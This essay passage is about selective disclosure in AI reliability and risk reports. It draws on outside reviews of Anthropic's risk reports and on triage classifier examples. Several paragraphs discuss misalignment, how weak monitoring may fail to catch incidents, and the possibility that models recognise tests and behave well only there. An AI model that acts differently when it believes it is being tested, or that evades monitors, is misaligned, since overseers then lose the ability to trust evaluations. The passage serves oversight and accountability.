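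### When the reader sees only part of the evidence

Even a detailed report can mislead if its author chooses which evidence to include. A clear recent example concerns Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic risk is a different subject from error rates in ordinary use, but readers of both kinds of report must judge a system from a selection of its results.

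*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one section of the August 2026 report and was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

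The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

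A gap like this can arise without any intention to mislead. Suppose a monitor caught 60 of 100 incidents. The company publishes 50 of them, of which the monitor caught 45, and withholds the other 50, of which it caught 15. Someone who reads only the published incidents would estimate that the monitor catches 90% of incidents, when it caught 60%. The company may have withheld missed incidents because their details would teach someone how to avoid the monitor. It could publish the counts, 45 of 50 and 15 of 50, without describing any of the withheld incidents.

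METR had wider access for a later project, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

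A statement of how much a report's conclusions depend on redacted information is useful and takes little effort to write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on the published argument more than they could when most of the key evidence is missing.

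In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of a speedup, but it would be much weaker for hiding how often a product fails on a certain kind of input, since a competitor gains little from that knowledge and a customer may need it.

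Outside reviewers can also find that a conclusion is right but poorly supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

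Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations of its misalignment argument. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the report also disclosed a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic had failed to notice for eleven months, and revised an earlier risk rating because of it. Reliability reports should also correct earlier figures that turn out to be wrong, because users may still be acting on them.

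### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a weakness can help people exploit it. If suppliers learn that an invoice checker always pays invoices with a torn-off order number, a dishonest one can start tearing off the numbers. The company should therefore send torn invoices to a clerk before it publishes the weakness. If that isn't possible, the checker's developer can tell its customers in confidence. Secrecy offers limited protection anyway, since a supplier can discover the pattern by sending a few torn invoices. Many systematic errors also offer nothing to exploit. For example, if a triage classifier misses confused older patients, the only people who gain from knowing this are those who can protect the patients.

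A published weakness also becomes a target for training. If the triage supplier released the records of its 60 confused patients, a later version could learn those cases and miss none of them, while still missing a third of similar patients in the hospital. To avoid this, the supplier can publish a description of the slice, keep the records private and draw a new sample for each version. Targeted training can bring real gains, as it did with EvalTree, and testing on a new sample helps distinguish those gains from memorisation.

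Figures for small slices are noisy, so a supplier that tests more slices will find more bad ones by chance. If suppliers publish only their bad slices, a careful supplier can look worse than a less careful one. To address this, the specimen gives the number of slices tested and confirms the main pattern on new patients. A buyer can also require every supplier to report on the same slices. The supplier may have to combine very small slices to get a usable estimate and to avoid identifying patients.

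A report should include slices with too few cases for a reliable estimate, though some people would leave them out. Omitting the patients who needed interpreters would hide the fact that nobody knows how well the classifier works for them. An entry of "0 of 20 (0–16%)" is noisy, but it doesn't mislead anyone who reads the interval.

The objection that models change faster than reports is harder to answer. Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models only up to a date one month before publication. Rabanser and colleagues note that providers often update their models and that newer models aren't always more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. Repeating an automatic test with known answers mostly takes computing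 time. Doctors' ratings of harm and new samples of patients are slower and more expensive to obtain, so a supplier may have to reserve them for larger changes. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, offers a similar compromise. A manufacturer describes its planned changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews that plan in advance.

The retest should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose an update to the triage classifier corrects 210 errors among the 10,000 patients and introduces 190 new ones. Accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but nurses who had learned where the old version failed won't know where to expect the new errors. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) gives a related example of two thermometers based on learned models, which can both pass the standard tests and still disagree by an amount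 that depends on the temperature. Žliobaitė argues that tests of accuracy, calibration and robustness don't rule out such disagreement because they examine one model at a time. A short list of the inputs on which the two versions' outputs differ would help existing users more than a new average.

Long lists may also go unread. The August risk report has 186 pages, and few chatbot users will open it. The specimen is much shorter, but a nurse on a busy shift won't read it either. The nurse needs one instruction, to check confused patients over 75 who have no fever. The hospital's buyer needs the error rates, the operating point and the shared errors, and a regulator may want the records behind them.

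A hospital can avoid relying on the nurse's memory by having the software send those patients to a senior nurse automatically. Someone still has to read enough of the report to write that rule, and has to check after each software update whether it covers the right patients.
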